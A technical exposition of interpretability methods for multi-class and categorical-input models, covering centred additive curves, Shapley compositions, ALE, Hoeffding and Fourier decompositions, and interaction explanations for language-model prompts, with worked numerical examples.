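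For example, suppose a classifier gives a person equal probabilities for three classes, and a change in one feature raises the logits by 2, 0.5 and 0. The exponentials of these numbers are 7.39, 1.65 and 1, which add to 10.04. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the new probabilities.

| Class | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after | Change in logit minus the mean change |
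|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0.333 | 0.736 | +1.17 |
| B | +0.5 | 0.333 | 0.164 | −0.33 |
| C | 0 | 0.333 | 0.100 | −0.83 |

B's logit rises, but its probability halves because A's logit rises much more. Subtracting the mean change, 0.83, from all three changes is legitimate because it shifts every logit by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The signs in the last column match the directions in which the probabilities change.

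The gap between two classes' curves does not depend on the choice of g, because

ln( Pₖ / Pₗ ) = Fₖ − Fₗ,

and anything added to both logits drops out. In the example A gains 1.5 on B, so the ratio of their probabilities rises from 1 to e^1.5, or about 4.5. Zhang and colleagues prove a related fact about rankings. If a change in one feature raises A's logit by more than B's, then A's probability grows by a larger factor than B's (or shrinks by less), whatever the other features are.

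### Choosing curves that point the right way

Doctors who read a two-class curve look at where it rises or falls and where it jumps. Zhang and colleagues turned these habits into two axioms for models with more classes. The axiom of monotonicity requires the direction of each curve to agree with the average direction of the class's log-probability. For every feature i, class k and feature value v,

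fᵢₖ′(v) · E[ ∂ ln Pₖ / ∂xᵢ | xᵢ = v ] ≥ 0,

where the average runs over the cases that have this feature value. The axiom of smoothness requires the smoothest of all the equivalent sets of curves, meaning the one with the smallest total of squared slopes and squared jumps. Any jump that remains is then a real feature of the predictions.

Their post-processing algorithm takes a finished model and looks for the functions g that satisfy both axioms:

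1. At each value of a feature, compute the slope of every class's curve and the average slope of every class's log-probability.
2. Subtract the mean slope from all the slopes. This is centring, and on its own it gives the smoothest set, because a sum of squared differences from a common number is smallest when that number is the mean.
3. If this gives any class the wrong sign, move the subtracted amount to the nearest value at which no sign is wrong. This is the clipping step.
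4. Add the corrected slopes back up into curves. (At a jump, or between two categories, a difference takes the place of the slope.)

Every class receives the same correction, so the predictions do not change. With two classes, the procedure returns the original curve at half its height for one class and the mirror image of that halved curve for the other. In the pneumonia model, the rise of 0.62 between ages 50 and 86 becomes a rise of 0.31 for death and a fall of 0.31 for survival.

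Clipping matters when the classes are unequal. Suppose the same changes of 2, 0.5 and 0 apply to a person who starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. The new probabilities are 0.273, 0.061 and 0.666. B's probability has grown by about a fifth, but its centred change is still −0.33. If everyone in the data started from this point, the algorithm would subtract 0.5 instead of 0.83, leaving +1.5, 0 and −0.5, and B's curve would be flat. The axiom allows this because it forbids only opposite signs, so a flat stretch in a corrected curve does not necessarily mean that the class's probability is constant there.

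A more serious limit follows from the same numbers. One change in one feature halves B's probability for the first person and raises it for the second. The slope of a class's log-probability is

∂ ln Pₖ / ∂xᵢ = fᵢₖ′ − Σⱼ Pⱼ · fᵢⱼ′,

so a class gains when its logit rises faster than the average of all the logits, weighted by their current probabilities. These weights differ from person to person. If the data contain both kinds of people, no curve for B can be right for all of them, and the corrected curve is right only on average. Two-class curves do not have this problem.

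Users of standard software may have to do the centring themselves. *EBM Internals*, part of the documentation for the popular additive-model package InterpretML, lists the scores from a small three-class example. For the country feature, the three class scores sum to −0.08 for Fiji and 0.15 for Peru. In a centred model, the two sums would be equal.

### Twelve outcomes for newborn children

Zhang and colleagues tried their method on records of all 3,961,221 live births in the United States in 2011, each with 85 features. The 12 classes are survival, the ten most common causes of death, and all other causes together. More than 99 percent of the children survived.

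The usual way to plot such a model is to pick a reference class, here "alive", and show every other class relative to it. This means choosing g so that the reference curve is zero everywhere. In this view, all 11 curves fall as birthweight rises from 0 to 3,000 grams, and all 11 fall as the Apgar score (a rating of the newborn's general condition, from 0 to 10) rises from 0 to 9. Low weight and a low score therefore appear to raise the risk of death from nearly every cause. A medical expert who saw the plots found them misleading and asked why the risk did not differ more by cause.

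In the corrected curves, low birthweight is associated with a higher risk of death from complications of preterm birth, problems with the placenta or cord, respiratory distress, bacterial sepsis and haemorrhage. The risk of sudden unexpected death is only slightly higher for small babies, and the risk of a fatal accident is lower for the smallest ones. Deaths from congenital malformations peak at a birthweight of about 1.5 kilograms. For the Apgar score, the risks from respiratory distress, circulatory problems and haemorrhage peak at scores of around 3 or 4, while the risk of sudden unexpected death hardly depends on the score. Medical experts confirmed the birthweight patterns.

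The first set of plots correctly showed the log-ratio of each cause to survival. Where survival is nearly certain, this is almost the same as the log-probability of the cause, but the two differ where survival is in doubt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for very small babies the probability of survival drops from 0.99 to 0.50 and the probability of a fatal accident drops from 0.0004 to 0.0003. Accidents have become rarer, but their ratio to survival has risen by about half. A plausible reason for the real pattern is that many of the smallest babies die of other causes first. A plot against a reference class shows how probable an outcome is relative to that class, so it misleads people who read it as a plot of risk.

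Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, still describe multiple classes as a challenge even for simple additive models, and give the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues as the response. In *ParamBoost*, Salvadé and Hillel (2026) instead restrict the model by letting the user assign each feature to the logit of a single class. If the time a walk would take appears only in the logit for walking, and lowers it, then a longer walk makes walking less likely and every other mode more likely for every traveller. In a test on 81,086 London trips by foot, bicycle, public transport or car, the assignment did not hurt accuracy. The prediction error (cross-entropy, lower is better) was 0.6744 with it and 0.6749 without. Further constraints on the direction and curvature of the curves raised the error only to 0.6757.

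This restriction makes the model less realistic. Since a longer walk doesn't change the other three logits, it must raise the probabilities of cycling, public transport and driving by the same factor, even for someone who has no car. The restriction also suits only features that belong to one class, such as walking time, and not those like a traveller's age, which could affect all four.

### Shapley values for a whole list of probabilities

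Practitioners usually explain many-class predictions by computing separate Shapley values for each class against the rest. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, object that this loses the connection between the classes. When each class's log-odds are explained this way and the features are added one at a time, the intermediate results may not be valid probabilities.

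Their alternative treats the whole list of probabilities as one point in a space called the simplex, which is a triangle when there are three classes. The statistician John Aitchison defined an arithmetic for this space in which only the ratios between probabilities matter. Adding two points means multiplying them class by class and rescaling the result to sum to 1. Multiplying a point by a number means raising each probability to that power and rescaling. The uniform distribution serves as zero, and updating a prior by Bayes' rule is an addition.

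Logarithms turn this into ordinary arithmetic. The centred log-ratio of class k is the logarithm of its probability minus the mean logarithm over all classes:

cₖ = ln pₖ − (1/K) · Σⱼ ln pⱼ.

For a softmax classifier, the centred log-ratio of a class equals its logit minus the mean logit. Yamada, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex*, trace this link to the fact that neither quantity changes when the same constant is added to every logit. In the worked example with equal starting probabilities, the centred log-ratios move from (0, 0, 0) to (1.17, −0.33, −0.83), as shown in the last column of the table. The length of this move, the square root of the summed squares, is 1.47.

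A Shapley composition is an ordinary Shapley value computed in this space. It is the average movement of the point when a feature is revealed, so each feature's contribution has both a size and a direction, towards some classes and away from others.

Noé and colleagues present a theorem that this is the only quantity on the simplex with three properties: linearity in the model, equal treatment of features that contribute equally, and contributions that add up to the full move from the average to the prediction. These properties are not quite enough, because dividing the move equally among all features, useful or not, also satisfies them. Shapley's further condition, that a feature which never changes anything gets nothing, rules out this equal division.

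Noé and colleagues' main example is a *versicolor* flower from the Iris data set. A support vector machine assigns the flower to one of three species from four measurements. The contributions have lengths of 1.27 for petal width, 1.02 for petal length, 0.36 for sepal width and 0.28 for sepal length, so the petal measurements contribute most to the classification. They point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Petal length has a component of only 0.01 towards the species *virginica*, so Noé and colleagues conclude that it has little influence on the probability of that species.

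That last step is unsafe for the same reason that centred curves sometimes need clipping. A component of zero means that the ratio of a class's probability to the geometric mean of all the class probabilities stays the same, but the probability itself can still change. If three classes start at one third each and their centred log-ratios move by +1, −1 and 0, the probability of the third class falls to 0.245.

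### From one prediction to the whole function

The Iris figures concern one flower, but a global account is easy to derive for an additive model. As with two classes, when unknown features are averaged over their overall distribution, a feature's Shapley composition at the value v equals its centred curves at v, minus their average over the data. The centred curves therefore contain the explanations of all possible predictions.

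For any other model, the analyst has to compute the compositions for many cases and plot each class's component against the feature's value. If the features are independent and the points lie on a thin line, the feature's effect on the log-ratio scale depends little on the other features. A vertical spread means the feature interacts with others.

Functional ANOVA carries over as well. Centre the logits, decompose each class's centred logit separately, and add up the variances over the classes. With independent features, the variance share of a set S of features is

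Σₖ Var( f_S,ₖ ) / Σₖ Var( Fₖ ).

If the model is additive and the feature in the worked example is a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, the feature's main effect is plus or minus (0.58, −0.17, −0.42). It contributes 0.34 + 0.03 + 0.17 = 0.54 to the numerator. This result does not depend on which equivalent set of curves the software returns.

The algorithm that Noé and colleagues use to estimate the compositions assumes independent features and needs more computation as features are added. The geometry also gives every class the same weight. A tenfold increase counts as much for a cause of death that affects one child in ten thousand as for one that affects one in a hundred, so a model's erratic predictions for very rare classes can dominate the total. Someone who cares mainly about common outcomes should report the classes separately or work with probabilities, which have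 interactions that the logits do not.

### Pairs of features and hundreds of classes

Models that only add up single-feature curves are sometimes much less accurate than models that allow interactions. On a data set of seven forest types, the additive model of Zhang and colleagues reached a balanced accuracy (the share of correct predictions in each class, averaged over the classes) of 0.538, while boosted trees with unrestricted interactions reached 0.938. On their four other data sets, the gap was below 0.05.

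Adding pairwise terms brings the redundancy back in a worse form, because one can add any function of two features to all the logits. For example, adding x₁·x₂ to every logit of a purely additive classifier gives each logit an interaction but leaves the predictions unchanged. An interaction affects the log-ratios between classes only if it remains after centring, so the logits have to be centred before any search for interactions.

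The number of plots also grows quickly. The infant mortality model, with 12 classes and 85 features, has 1,020 curves. Including all 3,570 pairs of features would add 42,840 heat maps. Even one heat map can be hard to read. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that common methods learn surfaces too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or check, and therefore allows each pair only a single smooth hill or valley. Koike tests this on regression and two-class problems. With more classes, each pair would need either a surface per class or one shared by all classes.

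Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, take the second course. Their model selects a fixed number of features and pairs during training, and learns one shape for each. A class uses that shape multiplied by its own coefficient:

Fₖ(x) = αₖ + Σᵢ wₖᵢ · fᵢ(xᵢ) + (the same for the chosen pairs).

A reader needs one plot per feature or pair and a table of coefficients. The softmax redundancy is simple here, because adding the same number to all the classes' coefficients for one shape doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Subtracting the mean coefficient removes it. The drawback is that a feature has to separate every pair of classes along the same curve, so it cannot tell class A from B only at low values and A from C only at high ones. The tables can also still be long. The larger setting in Kishimoto and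 colleagues' speed tests keeps 500 features and 500 pairs, which for ten classes means 1,000 plots and 10,000 coefficients.

When a classifier has hundreds of classes, researchers have mostly shown only a sample of its curves. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) applied an additive model to 200 bird species, described by features such as striped wings or a needle-shaped beak, and displayed the strongest curves for six species chosen at random. A reader can check whether the model uses features sensibly to identify one of these species, but can't see the other 194 species or any of the weaker curves.

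A tree of classes gives a more systematic way to read a large model. At each branching point, Yamada and colleagues define contrasts that compare the groups below it, one fewer than the number of branches. For K classes this makes K − 1 contrasts in total, which together contain all the information in the probabilities. A reader could start with the curves for "water birds against land birds" and go down to single species only where necessary. Each contrast is a weighted sum of logits, so an additive model stays additive. Yamada and colleagues tested the method on biological measurements such as gut bacteria, and propose classifiers as a further use.

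However, the contrasts compare geometric means, which can differ sharply from the groups' total probabilities. A group with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.0001 has a geometric mean of about 0.006. A group with 0.1 and 0.1 has a geometric mean of 0.1, so the contrast favours the second group although the first is twice as likely. Comparing totals would avoid this, but the log-ratio of two totals is generally no longer a sum of one-feature curves.

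The labels are even harder to understand. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) reduce a many-class decision to differences between logits, each of which is additive if the model is. One difference curve per feature is enough to show why the bird model prefers one species to another, but 200 species form 19,900 pairs. The 199 comparisons with a single reference species determine all the rest. However, the model predicts a species only where its logit exceeds the other 199, and the species with the next-highest logit changes from one region of the input space to another.

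## Categorical inputs: describing a function without order or slopes

The previous two sections covered different types of model output but kept the inputs numeric. Many inputs, such as blood group, region and employer, are categories with no natural order. Increasing such an input by one unit has no meaning, so a function of these inputs has no slopes.

Some regression tools, such as partial dependence and functional ANOVA with independent inputs, work unchanged for categorical inputs like blood group because they don't use the order of the values. The main effect of a categorical input is a list with one number per category.

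A list of values for unordered categories has no fixed shape. If three categories have the values 1, 5 and 2, a line through them has a peak in one order and rises steadily in another. The irregularity of curves, one of the four dimensions on which Räz compares models, therefore doesn't apply. The number of different values is a better guide to how easy the list is to grasp. A list of fifty employers, for example, is easy to grasp if forty-eight of them share one value. Coding the categories as 1, 2 and 3 doesn't solve the problem, because a linear model must then give the second category a value exactly halfway between those of the other two.

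### Accumulated local effects

When inputs depend on each other, partial dependence has a weakness that accumulated local effects, or ALE, were designed to avoid. To compute partial dependence at a height of 1.50 metres, the software gives everyone that height, including people who weigh 120 kilograms, and the model may have seen hardly any such people. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed using only small changes around real cases:

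1. Divide the range of the input into short intervals.
2. For each case in an interval, compute how much the output changes when the input moves from the lower end to the upper end and the other inputs stay the same.
3. Average these changes within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the resulting curve so that its mean is zero.

With ever shorter intervals and a smooth function, this becomes

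ALE(x₁) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂x₁ | X₁ = z ] dz − constant,

where the integral runs from the lowest value of the input up to x₁. Averaging changes is essential. If the software averaged the outputs of people who are about 1.50 metres tall, the curve would mix the effect of height with that of weight. The method is still in use, and *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) builds a global importance measure on it.

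Categories have no natural order, so there is no next value to move to. The usual workaround is to order them so that categories whose members have similar values of the other inputs are next to each other. Each step between neighbours then serves as an interval.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a model adds 1 to the score of homeowners in the West and 0 to everyone else's. The three regions have equal populations, and the share of people who own their home is 90 percent in the North, 50 percent in the West and 10 percent in the South. Each step averages the change in score over everyone in the two regions it connects, so the step from North to West is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, the step from South to West is 0.3, and the step from North to South is 0.

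| Order of regions | North | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, South, West | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| South, North, West | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| North, West, South | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The table shows values relative to the North. The similarity rule selects the last order because the West lies between the other two regions in home ownership. In that order, the South appears to score 0.4 higher than the North, although the model treats the two regions identically. This doesn't happen in an additive model, because each step is the same for everyone and the steps add up to the same differences in any order. When categories interact with other inputs, an ALE plot depends on the order chosen for the categories, which has nothing to do with the model.

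### Dummy variables and interactions that do not exist

Most software converts a categorical input into numbers by one-hot coding, which gives each category its own column of zeros and ones, called a dummy variable. Exactly one dummy is 1 in every row. Ferrere and colleagues warn that this creates fictitious interactions between the dummies.

Consider a decision tree with colour as its only input. It outputs 1 if the colour is red, otherwise 2 if it is green, and otherwise 6. A function of one input cannot contain an interaction. But in terms of the dummies for red and green, the tree also has an output for an object that is both red and green: it asks about red first, so it outputs 1. The interaction formula for two-class classifiers then gives

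D = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 1 − 1 − 2 + 6 = 4.

If all four combinations were equally likely, the interaction would account for 24 percent of the variance. A second tree that tests for green first gives the same output for every real object. But its D is 5 and its interaction accounts for 42 percent of the variance, and both figures come entirely from an object that cannot exist.

On real objects, both trees compute the plain sum 6 − 5·red − 4·green. Treating the colour column as one input throughout the analysis solves the problem, even if the model receives dummy variables.

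### Fair coins and parity functions

The simplest categorical inputs have two values. If we write these as +1 and −1, and if every combination of d such inputs is equally likely, functional ANOVA coincides with a classical tool of computer science, the Fourier expansion of Boolean functions:

f(x) = Σ c_S · χ_S(x), where χ_S(x) is the product of the inputs in S.

The sum runs over all sets S of inputs. Each χ_S is a parity function, which equals +1 if an even number of the inputs in S are −1, and −1 if an odd number are. The coefficient c_S is the average of f(x)·χ_S(x) over all combinations of input values. Different parity functions are uncorrelated and all except the constant have variance 1, so a set's share of the variance is its squared coefficient divided by the sum of all squared coefficients except the constant's.

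The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁·x₂ from the first section is already in this form, with three coefficients of 1. When the inputs are unbalanced, these coefficients stay the same but the variance shares change. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that the match with functional ANOVA holds only for independent, evenly balanced inputs. Real data rarely meet both conditions.

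### An exact decomposition for dependent categories

In 2026 Ferrere and colleagues generalised the parity functions to inputs with any number of categories and any dependence between them. For one input, choose a reference category, say the last one. For every other category z, define a function that equals 1/p(z) in category z, −1/p(last) in the reference category, and 0 elsewhere, where p is the probability of the category. Its average is

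p(z)·1/p(z) − p(last)·1/p(last) = 1 − 1 = 0,

whatever the probabilities are. For a set A of inputs, choose a category zᵢ other than the reference for each input in A, and define

φ(x) = ∏ ( 1[xᵢ = zᵢ] − 1[xᵢ = last] ) / p_A(x_A).

The product runs over the inputs in A, each bracketed condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and p_A(x_A) is the probability of their combination of values. The numerator is always −1, 0 or +1. Dividing by the probability gives rare combinations more weight and cancels the probability in every average. If φ belongs to the pair x₁ and x₂ and g depends on x₁ alone, the average of φ·g contains, for each value of x₁, one term with +g(x₁) and one with −g(x₁). These cancel, so the pair's function is uncorrelated with any function of x₁ alone, as functional ANOVA requires.

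An input with N categories has N − 1 such functions, and a pair has (N₁ − 1)(N₂ − 1). Together with the constant, the total equals the number of possible combinations. If every combination can occur, exactly one weighted sum of these functions reproduces the model, and its coefficients c solve the linear system

Γc = μ.

Each entry of the matrix Γ is the average product of two of the functions, and each entry of μ is the average product of one function and the model's output. When the inputs are independent, the entries of Γ that pair functions of different sets of inputs are zero, so each set has its own small system of equations. Dependence links the systems, so they have to be solved together.

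Suppose, for example, that the two inputs of x₁ + x₂ + x₁·x₂ agree 80 percent of the time. Both are +1 with probability 0.4, both are −1 with probability 0.4, and each mixed combination has probability 0.1. The pair's function is then 1/0.4 = 2.5 when the inputs agree and −1/0.1 = −10 when they differ. Solving the system gives a constant of 0.6, the same main effects x₁ and x₂ as before, and a coefficient of 0.16 for the pair. The interaction is therefore +0.4 when the inputs agree and −1.6 when they differ. When both inputs are +1, the parts add up to 0.6 + 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 3, which matches the original function's value.

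When the inputs are dependent, the function can still be decomposed, but the variances of the terms no longer have to add up to the variance of the output. Here each main effect has variance 1 and the interaction has variance 0.64, but the output has variance 3.84. The remaining 1.2, almost a third of the total, comes from the correlation between the two main effects, and there is no natural way to divide it between them. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) treats the general case of two binary inputs, which needs only three numbers: the probability that each input is 1 and the probability that both are.

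Solving the full system is practical up to about 10,000 combinations. It took half a second on a data set of car ratings with all 1,728 combinations of six inputs, and 54 seconds on a nursery-school data set with 12,960 combinations.

### When most combinations never occur

Real tables usually contain a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. A data set of 8,124 mushrooms with 22 categorical inputs, for instance, covers 8,124 of about 10¹⁴. There are then far more functions φ than distinct rows, and many different weighted sums reproduce the model equally well. Ferrere and colleagues choose among them with a greedy procedure:

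1. List the functions in order: the constant, then those for single inputs, then pairs, triples and so on.
2. Go down the list and keep a function only if no weighted sum of those already kept reproduces it on the data.
3. Stop when there are as many functions as distinct rows, or earlier if the budget runs out.
4. Solve the linear system for the functions kept.

The order favors simple descriptions, but it also lets an arbitrary detail, such as how the columns are arranged, decide which input gets the credit.

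The clearest case is two binary inputs that are always equal. Suppose the output is 10 when both are 0 and 20 when both are 1, and that the two cases are equally common. The constant is 15, which leaves −5 or +5 to attribute to the inputs. The functions for x₁ and x₂ take identical values in both rows, so once the procedure has kept the first, it skips the second and attributes everything to x₁. With the columns swapped, it would attribute everything to x₂. An even split would fit equally well, as would one in which x₁ adds 50 and x₂ subtracts 40, because these descriptions give different outputs only when x₁ and x₂ differ, which never happens.

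The same thing happens in a synthetic test by Ferrere and colleagues, where the output is the sign of x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ and x₃ always equals x₂. Their method attributes 78 percent of the variance to x₁, 11 percent to x₂, 11 percent to the interaction between x₁ and x₂, and none to x₃. This correctly describes the outputs on the data, but the formula does use x₃, with the opposite sign to x₂. That matters to anyone who plans to change x₂ or x₃ without changing the other.

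In the second case, the combinations (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) occur but (1,1) does not, as with the red and green dummies from the colour example. If the colours are equally common, the functions are as follows.

| Colour | x₁ (red) | x₂ (green) | Output | Function for x₁ | Function for x₂ | Function for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3 |
| Green | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3/2 | −3 | −3 |
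| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 3/2 | −3 |

Three rows need three functions, and the constant and the two single-input functions are enough:

output = 3 + (10/9)·(function for x₁) + (8/9)·(function for x₂).

For blue this gives 3 + 5/3 + 4/3 = 6. Switching red on lowers the output by 5 and switching green on lowers it by 4, as in the plain sum above. The procedure never reaches the pair, so the fictitious interaction disappears. The same would happen with any three outputs, because an interaction between two binary inputs can be detected only when all four combinations of their values are present.

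The last column of the table shows a mistake in the theory. An interaction should average zero, but this one averages (3 − 3 − 3)/3 = −1. Ferrere and colleagues state that their functions satisfy the orthogonality condition for every pattern of data, but the +1s and −1s in their proof cancel only if all the combinations within the set occur. This problem does not affect main effects, because each category occurs in the data. However, an interaction that the method extracts from sparse data may contain part of the constant or of a main effect.

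The lack of a unique answer is a separate problem that no algorithm can fix. Ferrere and colleagues rightly attribute it to the data, since any additive description of sparse categories has the same problem. In their 2025 article, they replaced the greedy procedure with a fit that penalises large and numerous coefficients, and acknowledged that no canonical choice exists. Their version for continuous inputs avoids the problem by assuming that every combination within a box has a probability density above some positive minimum. With categories, it is sensible to run the procedure again with the order of the columns reversed. Inputs whose credit moves to other inputs are better described as a group.

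### How much main effects capture in real models

Ferrere and colleagues applied the method on a laptop to five models with large or sparse inputs. They first kept only main effects, which means finding the sum of one-input functions closest to each model's outputs. R² is the share of the variance in those outputs that the sum reproduces.

| Data | Inputs | Rows | Model | Functions kept | R² | Time |
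|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms (edible or poisonous) | 22 | 8,124 | Boosted trees | 86 | about 1 | 0.3 s |
| Poker hands | 10 | 25,000 | Transformer | 76 | 0.003 | 1.8 s |
| Connect-4 positions | 42 | 67,000 | Random forest | 83 | 0.45 | 10 s |
| Dota2 matches | 113 | 102,000 | Deep network | 112 | 0.36 | 23 s |
| MNIST digits in black and white | 784 | 60,000 | Neural network | 674 | 0.54 | 10 s |

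The mushroom model consists of 100 trees, each of which can combine up to five inputs, yet on the mushrooms in the data it behaves like a sum of 22 lists. Odour, gill colour and spore colour matter most. This may be partly because some combinations of features are missing from the data, as in the three-colour example, and the sum could go wrong on a mushroom with an unfamiliar mix of features.

Ferrere and colleagues explain the MNIST model through its probability that an image shows a 3. Adding interactions between neighbouring pixels raises R² to 0.77 with 2,500 functions (90 seconds), 0.83 with 5,000 (5 minutes) and 0.86 with 10,000 (15 minutes), so the last doubling adds only 0.03. Some of the rise in R² may come from flexibility alone, because the fit and the R² use the same images, and with as many functions as distinct rows the R² would be 1 for any model. Nobody can read 10,000 terms,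 and the pixel effects that a person could view as a single picture explain only about half of the variance, though that figure might be quite different on the log-odds scale.

The poker model classifies hands correctly 98 percent of the time from the rank and suit of each of five cards, but its main effects, meaning the best sum of single-card effects, explain only 0.3 percent of the variance. The rules of poker make this unavoidable, because one card gives almost no information about the class of the hand. For example, a hand contains a pair if two cards have the same rank, and in a full deck the chance of this is the same whether the first card is a seven or a king.

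Pairs of cards are much more informative. The number of pairs that match in rank, out of the ten possible, is 0 for five different ranks, 1 for one pair, 2 for two pairs, 3 for three of a kind, 4 for a full house and 6 for four of a kind. This count is a sum of ten pairwise interactions, and it separates all of these hands. But the probability of a particular class is not such a sum. For hands from a full deck, a linear function of the count explains about 73 percent of the variance in whether all five ranks are different, and the rest requires interactions of three or more cards. As with removable interactions, these higher-order interactions arise because the output is a nonlinear transformation of a simpler quantity, in this case the count.

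So a function can be easy to understand and still have no useful low-order description. People learn the rules of poker in minutes because the rules refer to relations between cards, such as "same rank" and "same suit", which a list of effects for each card cannot express. We can reasonably hope that main effects and a few pairwise interactions will suffice for tables in which each column contributes its own evidence, like the mushroom data. That hope is much less reasonable where the output depends on whether inputs match, as in games, images and language. Recoding the inputs can help. For example, replacing the ten columns with counts of matching ranks and suits makes most of the interactions unnecessary.

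Importance scores give a partial answer in such cases. With 5,000 functions and the unexplained remainder divided equally among the inputs, Ferrere and colleagues attribute about 18 percent of the total importance to each rank and about 2 percent to each suit. Attention rollout, a method that traces how a transformer combines its inputs, gives about 13 and 7 percent. The first result fits the game better, since suits matter only for flushes, but neither result shows what the rules are.

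### How far this reaches for text

A prompt to a language model is also a list of categorical inputs, with one word or word fragment at each position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of length 100, so a decomposition over all of them is infeasible. Researchers have instead applied Fourier methods to a much smaller function. They take one prompt, replace some of its words with a mask, and record how the output changes. Each word becomes a binary input, kept or masked. Researchers can decide whether to mask each word with a separate fair coin flip, which makes the inputs independent and balanced, so the plain parity expansion is the right one.

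A prompt of 100 words still has 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients, and *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on nearly all of them being close to zero. Its algorithm runs the model on masks chosen so that the coefficients fall into 256 bins and only the sum in each bin is visible. Many bins contain a single large coefficient. To identify it, the algorithm repeats the runs with a group of words switched from kept to masked, or from masked to kept. The coefficient changes sign if the group contains an odd number of its words, so the pattern of signs over several groups identifies the words. An error-correcting code, of the kind that protects messages on noisy lines, makes this robust. The algorithm then subtracts the coefficients it has found and searches the remaining bins again.

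SPEX handles inputs of about 1,000 words, whereas earlier methods for finding interactions handled about 20. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX finds the double negative. In a question-answering task with 128 sentences of background text, its most important three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. Kang and colleagues report that SPEX reproduced the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs up to 20 percent more faithfully than single-word scores did. They warn that it can fail if the coefficients are not sparse.

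SPEX needs around 20,000 model runs for a prompt with 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this about tenfold by fitting boosted trees to the masked outputs and reading the Fourier coefficients off the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the trees' accuracy. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues observed that when a set of words has a large coefficient, more than 80 percent of the subsets formed by removing one word do too, and their method exploits this pattern. The parity functions themselves may account for part of it. A model that reacts only when three particular words are all present has eight coefficients of equal size, one for every subset of the three words, including the empty one. This makes one simple rule look like a hierarchy of eight terms. It is therefore better to convert the result into "all of these words are present" terms, which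 Kang and colleagues describe as straightforward.

Work from 2026 supports the claim of sparsity. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that the strongest 3 to 5 percent of interactions closely reproduce a model's output for every possible masking of an input. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) notes that ProxySPEX discards the coefficients beyond the first 95 percent of the total squared size, and introduces a successor, ProxySHAP, that avoids the Fourier step. A short list of interactions can still be hard to read, because complex Boolean interactions between words remain difficult for researchers to interpret, according to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026).

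All these results describe one prompt at a time. Kang and colleagues call their explanations "sample-specific", and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) describes ProxySPEX as approximating a model's "local decision behavior". Explaining a thousand prompts produces a thousand functions, which are hard to combine because the third word of one prompt does not correspond to the third word of another. Finding the double negative in one film review does not show how the model handles double negatives in general. In Räz's terms, these functions explain single predictions, though in more detail than a list of word scores.

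A global description is feasible for a limited family of prompts. An analyst can write a template with six slots, such as the applicant's occupation, the tone of the letter and the type of loan, and allow three or four options in each. With the same numbers of options as the car data, the template produces 1,728 prompts, far fewer than the model runs SPEX needs for a single long prompt. Every combination occurs equally often, so the decomposition is unique, the variance shares add up, and the interactions are pure. The result describes the model completely on those 1,728 prompts but does not cover prompts outside the template.

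## Mixed inputs: comparing numbers with categories

Most real tables contain both numbers and categories. A model of house prices might use floor area, which is a number, and type of heating, which is a category. A reader can study each input separately, with a curve for floor area and a list of values for heating. Comparing their importance is harder, because the curve has a slope in euros per square metre, while the list has only differences in euros between heating types.

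### One function, several rankings

In the model f = x + 0.5·c, x is uniform between 0 and 1, and c is independent of x and equals 0 or 1. The slope of f in x is 1, and changing c from 0 to 1 raises f by 0.5. Comparing these two figures directly is meaningless, because measuring x in hundredths would cut the slope to 0.01 without changing any prediction.

Variance shares do not depend on the units. The variance of x is 1/12, or 0.083, and the variance of 0.5·c is 0.25·p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of cases with c = 1. If p is one half, c contributes 0.0625, so x has 57 percent of the variance and c has 43 percent. If p is one tenth, c contributes 0.0225 and its share falls to about 21 percent, although switching c still changes the output by 0.5 in every case.

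Other common measures rank the inputs differently.

| Measure | x | c, if p = 0.5 | c, if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible change in the output | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change after one step (0.1 in x, 0 to 1 in c) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average size of the Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Variance of the main effect | 0.083 | 0.0625 | 0.0225 |

When p = 0.5, x ranks first by largest change and by variance, c ranks first by the size of one step, and the two tie by Shapley value. The Shapley values are x − 0.5 for x and 0.5·(c − p) for c. If p falls to 0.1, so that c = 1 is rare, the Shapley value of c for a case with c = 1 rises from 0.25 to 0.45, while c's share of the variance halves.

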